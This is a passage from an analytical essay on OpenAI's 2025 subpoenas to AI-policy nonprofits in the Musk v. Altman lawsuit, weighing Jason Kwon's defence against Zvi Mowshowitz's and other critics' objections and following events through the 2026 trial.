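The "or" before "its potential impact" matters too. Because of it, a document about SB 53 did not have to mention OpenAI to be covered. Read literally, the request takes in:

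- draft amendments, and notes about which provisions Encode would give up to get the bill passed;
- messages with legislators and their staff about who might vote for it;
- emails from student volunteers who were helping with the campaign;
- anything a current or former employee of an AI company had told Encode about the need for whistleblower protection;
- discussions of how the bill would affect Google or Anthropic.

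None of this bears on whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether he harassed OpenAI. Some of it would have been very useful to OpenAI, which was asking the governor's office for changes to the same bill that month. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that people who had spoken to Encode in confidence about a whistleblower bill would not want OpenAI to read their messages.

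The part of request 7 about Musk was also mostly unnecessary, because request 2 already asked about coordination with Musk in Encode's "advocacy, lobbying, public statements, or policy positions" on OpenAI. If OpenAI's lawyers wanted to be sure that this included SB 53, they could have asked only for documents about Musk's involvement in the bill. Most of what request 7 added was unrelated to Musk.

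Encode's claim to privilege was strong for its internal strategy on the bill but less certain for some of the messages that Calvin found most alarming. Under the Proposition 8 ruling, an email asking an outsider for support might not count as private strategy, and Encode's correspondence with legislators could raise that problem. Encode could have made the simpler objection that those messages were irrelevant to Musk's lawsuit. Mowshowitz's reaction ("truly insane") is therefore easier to defend than a purely constitutional argument. The subpoena's wording shows that OpenAI's lawyers asked for far more than the stated purpose required, but not why.

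### Kwon's defence

Kwon began his first reply with the lawsuit, writing that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for financial gain and that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support. He found it strange for a safety organization to side with Musk. He said that a third party that puts itself into a case is subject to standard legal processes.

Mowshowitz replied, much as he had in September, that AI safety groups had their own reasons to oppose the restructuring, whoever had brought the lawsuit. He had little sympathy for Musk, whom he also accused of lawfare against OpenAI. His reply answers Kwon's suspicion well, particularly since Encode had supported only the part of Musk's motion about the restructuring.

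It does not answer the claim about legal process. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, answered that claim in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case. OpenAI could have subpoenaed Encode even if Encode had filed nothing. The brief explains why OpenAI noticed Encode, but it did not make Encode's work on SB 53 relevant to the case.

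Kwon's argument also couldn't explain the subpoenas to Tyler Johnston and his organization, the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief. In a second reply, Kwon said that several organizations had "joined in and ran campaigns backing [Musk's] opposition" to the restructuring. Mowshowitz had expected this answer. It is much weaker than the reason Kwon gave for Encode, because it would cast suspicion on anyone who publicly agreed with Musk about the restructuring.

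Kwon also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with a commercial competitor. Mowshowitz answered that the requests went "well beyond that", and those about OpenAI's governance and SB 53 did. Page argued that Encode's brief already contained the funding information. This was only partly true, because Encode had declared who paid for the brief but not who funded the organisation itself. Kwon's question about funding was fair, but answering it did not require most of the documents OpenAI had requested.

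He also acknowledged that OpenAI had "been asking for some time" who was funding Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53. A few lines later he said that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". Both statements could be true if OpenAI cared only about hidden competitors. But by his own account, OpenAI was using a lawsuit about its relationship with Musk to find out who was paying for a campaign on a state bill.

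Mowshowitz agreed that sending subpoenas is "totally a routine step", but wrote that sending such broad ones in response to an amicus brief is not. Kwon had defended the practice in general but not these particular requests. He also said that subpoenas don't "carry penalties", which is true of receiving one but not of ignoring one. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

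Kwon made his best argument in the second reply. He said that asking for "all" documents was standard because lawyers on each side object, negotiate and narrow a request before anyone produces anything. He wrote that his critics were focusing on one word and ignoring the hundreds that showed what OpenAI was really interested in. Mowshowitz jokingly advised him to stop digging, which didn't address the argument.

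Lawyers do make broad demands and narrow them later. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes a subpoena in a dispute over bitcoin that demanded all communications between a journalist named Sullivan and Wright, a man he had interviewed. The lawyers later narrowed it to a recording of the interview and testimony that Wright had made the statements in the article. By the time they told the court this, Sullivan had already had to ask a judge to quash the subpoena.

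But the main problem with the SB 53 request was its subject, and asking for only some of Encode's documents about the bill would not have fixed that. In the bitcoin case, "all" applied to conversations with one man on a subject that mattered to the lawsuit, whereas OpenAI applied it to a bill. There is also no sign that OpenAI tried to narrow its requests after Encode objected. Kwon said that the two sides' lawyers had been civil and that Encode's had denied having some documents and refused to answer other requests. Discovery had since closed, he wrote, "and that's that". This fits Calvin's account that the objection received no reply. OpenAI may never have much wanted the documents, which would make the original demand less threatening but also harder to justify.

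Kwon had a stronger defence on the use of a deputy. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers. Mowshowitz offered no rebuttal. The Midas Project's subpoenas arrived by email after a private firm in Oklahoma had tried to deliver them in person, so OpenAI does not seem to have had a policy of using law enforcement officers. Kwon also said that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised him. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Kwon was passing on what the law firm had told him, and neither man published any record of a call. Whether someone called Calvin bears on how frightening the evening was, but not on whether the requests were proper.

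Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments on "harmonization with other standards". Mowshowitz asked whether Kwon had seen the letter to Newsom, a fair reply in substance given the exception Lehane had requested. Kwon also noted that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53. This counts against the idea that the whole effort was about that bill, but Field reported that OpenAI asked another group, LASST, about two other California bills. Kwon's claim also makes the request to Encode harder to explain, because OpenAI had even less reason to ask for every document about SB 53 if it did not oppose the bill.

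### Why Mowshowitz lost his sympathy

In September Mowshowitz had believed that OpenAI was asking only about Musk and Meta. Even then he doubted that it was entitled to the information, and he suspected a mixture of intimidation, paranoia and a fishing expedition. But if OpenAI's leaders really were that paranoid, he "could understand their perspective in a sympathetic way". He wrote that after reading all nine requests, he no longer could. A sincere belief that Musk was secretly behind Encode would explain the questions about Musk's donations and messages, but not a demand for everything Encode had on a transparency bill.

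Mowshowitz allowed that the extreme demands might have been unintentional in an important sense, since lawyers often make such demands when their clients aren't watching. He still held OpenAI responsible, because it had been through something similar in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, exposed agreements under which departing staff risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI changed course quickly once the agreements became public, and Mowshowitz gave it credit for that.

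Kwon's replies therefore did more damage than the subpoenas alone. Mowshowitz said he would have been willing not to make the episode "that big a deal" if Kwon had apologized for overaggressive lawyers. Instead Kwon defended the requests as normal, and Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI would do the same again. He wrote that a prompt apology from Altman could still make him about 50% less concerned. One reader asked why it would, saying that Altman had apologized after earlier scandals and nothing inside the company had changed.

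## Routine litigation or intimidation: the evidence from October 2025 to December 2026

By Field's count, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October 2025: Encode, the Midas Project, LASST, CANI, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation (a charitable grantmaker) and Ekō (an international campaign group).

Encode is the only subpoenaed nonprofit known to have filed a brief in Musk's case. Michael Page, the former litigator who disputed Kwon's account of the law, noted in the thread Mowshowitz quotes that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed one. All four had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. Encode and LASST had backed an open letter called Not For Private Gain, Encode and the Midas Project had backed another that asked OpenAI for transparency, and Ekō had its own campaign. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI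 wanting to punish its critics, but it is almost as consistent with OpenAI suspecting that Musk was paying them, since he also wanted to stop the restructuring. OpenAI also seems not to have subpoenaed some obvious targets. The Tech Oversight Project, which had published the 50-page report *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena by late October.

OpenAI had the best excuse for asking the Future of Life Institute about Musk, who had donated to it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on 2 October. The San Francisco Foundation was a stranger choice. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring, and had told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI didn't have to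 take that denial on trust, so the subpoena's few questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta were fair. But OpenAI also asked for everything the foundation had about OpenAI's structure and governance.

### What the subpoenas cost the Midas Project

Tyler Johnston is the Midas Project's founder and only employee. On 19 August he was travelling in California when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal papers. Johnston and the Midas Project each received a 15-page subpoena, which asked for all the group's funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure. Mowshowitz, who read Johnston's subpoena, says it also covered any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company.

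Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". He told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the Midas Project's tax return, which showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year. That return doesn't rule out a gift the following year, but it makes the group an unlikely front for a billionaire.

The request about OpenAI's structure worried Johnston more. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the group's messages about its open letter, which more than 10,000 people had signed, contained private information about signatories. He wrote that complying would in practice have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

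Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, but even a good objection to the subpoena could not undo it.

### Whether such demands are normal

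Page wrote that nonprofits file amicus briefs on policy questions all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them. Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had no reason to suspect a state official of taking Musk's money. Page made a better legal argument, which was that nobody has a general right to know who funds their critics, but OpenAI's counterclaims did entitle it to ask outsiders about harassment by Musk if the requests were narrow and well-founded. He thought they were neither, since OpenAI's only basis for suspecting these groups was that they opposed the restructuring. Page acknowledged that he was not a neutral observer, because he had worked with several of the recipients on the Not For Private Gain letter.

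James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, went further and told Field it was "really hard" to see why it mattered to the lawsuit whether Musk had funded the nonprofits. Page was probably closer to the truth, because secret payments to OpenAI's critics could have supported the harassment claim and might also have damaged Musk as a witness. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all evidence about xAI because Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". That reasoning would cover a question about Musk's donations, but it does not help justify a demand for everything a nonprofit had written about SB 53.

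Grimmelmann's argument about cost is harder to answer. A small group would have to pay for an extensive search of its records or pay about as much to fight the subpoena in court. He thought such demands might be appropriate between two corporate giants but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the nonprofits' legal fees.

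Timothy Lee, a technology and law journalist, accused OpenAI of "scorched-earth legal tactics". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called that "extremely hyperbolic". Lee replied that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. Mowshowitz thought the phrase was a stretch but considered Lee's experience highly relevant. That experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most subpoenas to third parties never make the news. Grimmelmann also pointed to a comparable case, Musk's own litigation against nonprofits that had criticized X.

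A practising litigator who commented on Mowshowitz's October post was less alarmed. The commenter had recently answered a similarly overbroad subpoena, and called Calvin's decision to deny any link to Musk and refuse the rest "fairly typical and time-honored". The commenter thought OpenAI's lawyers were probably "overzealous in a boring, fishing expeditiony way", and that going to court to enforce the demands would have been a stronger sign of intimidation and bad faith.

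The litigator still didn't think the demands were acceptable, acknowledged that outside lawyers are expensive, and was much more critical of the idea of serving Calvin in his personal capacity. OpenAI had in fact sent personal subpoenas to Calvin, Johnston and Tegmark.

### What the magistrate judge criticized

Calvin and Mowshowitz both cited criticism of OpenAI by the magistrate judge who handled discovery disputes in the case. On 9 July 2025 the court had ruled that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant, according to Quartz. The judge reconsidered in August because of the amount of discovery and "potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying to use the July ruling to obtain, according to remarks quoted by Field. The ruling of 29 August postponed further discovery about the bid.

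The immediate dispute was over documents from Meta. Koenig's summary of the ruling mentions the bid, Meta and Zuckerberg, but no nonprofits. The phrase "potential discovery" might have covered the subpoenas to nonprofits, but there is no sign that the judge ruled on whether those subpoenas were proper.

Calvin described this fairly when he wrote that the judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. Mowshowitz was less careful when he answered Kwon about Encode's possible ties to a competitor, writing that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far its requests went. A reader would think the judge had criticized the demands on Encode.

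The two rulings help explain the timing. OpenAI sent several of its subpoenas to nonprofits and their staff in August, after the July ruling allowed it to seek evidence about the bid, and one of its requests to Calvin concerned the bid. The court closed that line of inquiry for the time being ten days after the man came to Johnston's door.

### Whether OpenAI tried to enforce the subpoenas

OpenAI does not appear to have asked the court to compel any of the nonprofits to answer. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a list of news stories about the case, includes no such motion between May and October 2025. The list could miss a minor filing, but Calvin said OpenAI never replied to his objection, and Kwon treated the matter as over once discovery had closed.

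By the litigator's standard, this counts in OpenAI's favor. But Quartz reported that OpenAI served Meta on 18 June, received objections on 2 July, discussed them with Meta four times and then went to court. OpenAI's lawyers knew how to pursue documents they wanted, so their silence toward Encode suggests that the demand was either careless or meant to have its effect just by being served.

Another possible reason OpenAI did not enforce the subpoenas is that a motion to do so might well have failed. After 29 August, a motion against a nonprofit would have gone to a judge who had just complained about the scope of OpenAI's discovery. The decision not to enforce them is therefore weak evidence of why OpenAI sent them.

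### Pressure, fishing or unrestrained lawyers

Calvin believed that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also wrote of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work. The evidence for deliberate pressure is circumstantial, and no internal OpenAI document or witness has publicly confirmed that the company meant to frighten anyone. OpenAI asked for Encode's documents on SB 53 while the legislature was still considering it, and it sent demands to individuals as well as their organizations. Johnston noted that his subpoena came in the critical weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to accept the restructuring, and suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to bury its critics in paperwork. But the lawsuit's schedule could also explain the timing, since discovery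 had closed by 10 October. The institute's subpoena also arrived after Newsom had signed SB 53, so OpenAI can't have sent all the subpoenas to influence that bill.

The breadth of the requests is better explained as a fishing expedition, a search for anything useful without good reason to think it exists. Bell told Field that OpenAI was "trying to figure out what we're doing strategically" about the restructuring, and the requests would have served that purpose well. OpenAI could have wanted to know its critics' plans without caring whether they were afraid. Page thought this possibility was less bad, but that the result was "an effective tax on criticism" either way, because lawyers cost money.

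Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and then failed to supervise them, and Mowshowitz took this third explanation seriously. Lee wasn't sure this was any better. "If you hire a bulldog lawyer and he mauls someone, that's on you," he wrote. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what was going on. Careless delegation would explain the sweeping standard language and the lack of follow-up.

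Routine litigation accounts less well for the requests about legislation. OpenAI asked Encode about SB 53, but it asked LASST about SB 1047, SB 53's vetoed predecessor, and AB 501, a bill that might have barred the restructuring. A lawyer copying a template for a lawsuit about Musk would not have included those bills by accident. Somebody chose different ones for different groups. That person could have been a junior lawyer at the outside firm who had read the groups' websites, but Kwon said that OpenAI had long wanted to know who was funding Encode's work on SB 53, which makes it difficult to blame the firm alone.

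The most plausible account combines these explanations. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics, its lawyers asked for much more than that suspicion could justify, and nobody who could have stopped them cared enough about the effect on small organizations to do so. This is less sinister than a plan to silence critics, but the recipients would have had trouble telling which of the two they were facing.

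### Achiam's dissent and Mowshowitz's requests

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company after reading Calvin's thread. "This doesn't seem great," he wrote, adding that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us", but thought there was enough public material to fight him with. He warned that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs".

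Achiam did not claim to know why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas. He wrote that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is closer to Lee's explanation than to Calvin's. Mowshowitz praised him for taking a real risk but did not hold it against OpenAI that Achiam felt at risk, since most companies reasonably expect employees not to criticize them in public without permission.

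Achiam and Mowshowitz both compared the episode with the 2024 affair over departing employees' non-disparagement agreements. Achiam called that affair the company's most significant crisis and said he had been reassured by how quickly everyone moved to correct it. Mowshowitz saw the quick correction as the important contrast, because Kwon was now defending the conduct. The comparison is imperfect, because in 2024 OpenAI could release people from agreements that still bound them. By the time Calvin spoke out, discovery was over and OpenAI had stopped asking for the documents, so it had little left to withdraw. It could still have admitted a mistake and promised not to repeat it.

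Mowshowitz wanted roughly that, preferably from Altman. He suggested that OpenAI say its "bulldog lawyers" had overstepped, that it should have prevented this, and that it was taking steps to keep it from happening again. Replying to the reader who doubted the value of such an apology, another commenter guessed that Mowshowitz prefers a leader who knows what proper behavior is, even if he doesn't always follow it, to one who neither knows nor cares. A third replied that sociopaths also know how society works. The skeptics have the stronger argument about words alone, but a public promise would at least have given critics something specific to hold OpenAI to the next time.

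Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI could show it wanted to do better by firing Lehane. This request has less to do with the subpoenas, since there is no public evidence that Lehane ordered or approved them, and Kwon was the executive who defended them. Lehane did write the letter to Newsom. Calvin also quoted a former campaign colleague of Lehane's who had told the *New Yorker* that "the goal was intimidation", but that remark was about an earlier campaign.

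### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month. Neither attorney general objected. California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware sent a letter of non-objection.

The critics won on some points. In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that only the nonprofit can appoint the new corporation's directors, and that it can also remove them. The corporation must consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's trial that it had used its authority to delay releases. The group called this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to do its job. Bell was less impressed, because the nonprofit and the corporation have largely the same directors. She told The Chronicle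 of Philanthropy that the two are "tied together."

Her continued criticism is also some evidence of the subpoenas' effect. They did not silence the San Francisco Foundation, and in February 2026 the Midas Project went on to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. It is much harder to know whether the subpoenas discouraged former employees from talking to such groups, or smaller groups from speaking up at all.

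OpenAI continued to accuse Musk of working against it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that on 6 April 2026 Kwon asked the two attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk in his efforts to block the restructuring. The trial began in Oakland later that month. Musk's side had retained Stuart Russell, who had supported Encode's brief in 2024, as an expert witness on AI safety. Encode's supporters and Musk's case therefore overlapped, but Russell's views on AI risk long predate the lawsuit, and neither of his connections was secret.

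After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI, but it did not settle whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, which was the question that Encode and the other nonprofits cared about. Earlier in May, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations had asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of evidence from the trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

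It is unclear what happened to OpenAI's counterclaims. The jury's finding concerned Musk's claims, and no court seems to have ruled since on the harassment allegations, which gave OpenAI its best reason to ask nonprofits about Musk.

By December 2026, no public evidence had emerged that Musk had paid for the nonprofits' campaigns. Neither Zuckerberg, whom Musk had approached about his bid for OpenAI, nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2026). This does not rule out OpenAI's theory, since the nonprofits never handed over everything OpenAI had requested. But OpenAI had many months of discovery from Musk himself, and it had strong reason to publicize a secret payment if it found one.

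OpenAI does not appear to have apologized for the subpoenas either. Mowshowitz had assumed from Kwon's defense that they would become "standard operating procedure", but no further round of subpoenas to OpenAI's critics has become public. That is only weak evidence against his prediction, because OpenAI can't send subpoenas without a lawsuit, and discovery in Musk's had closed. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. If that phase brings new discovery, it will be a better test of whether OpenAI has changed its approach.
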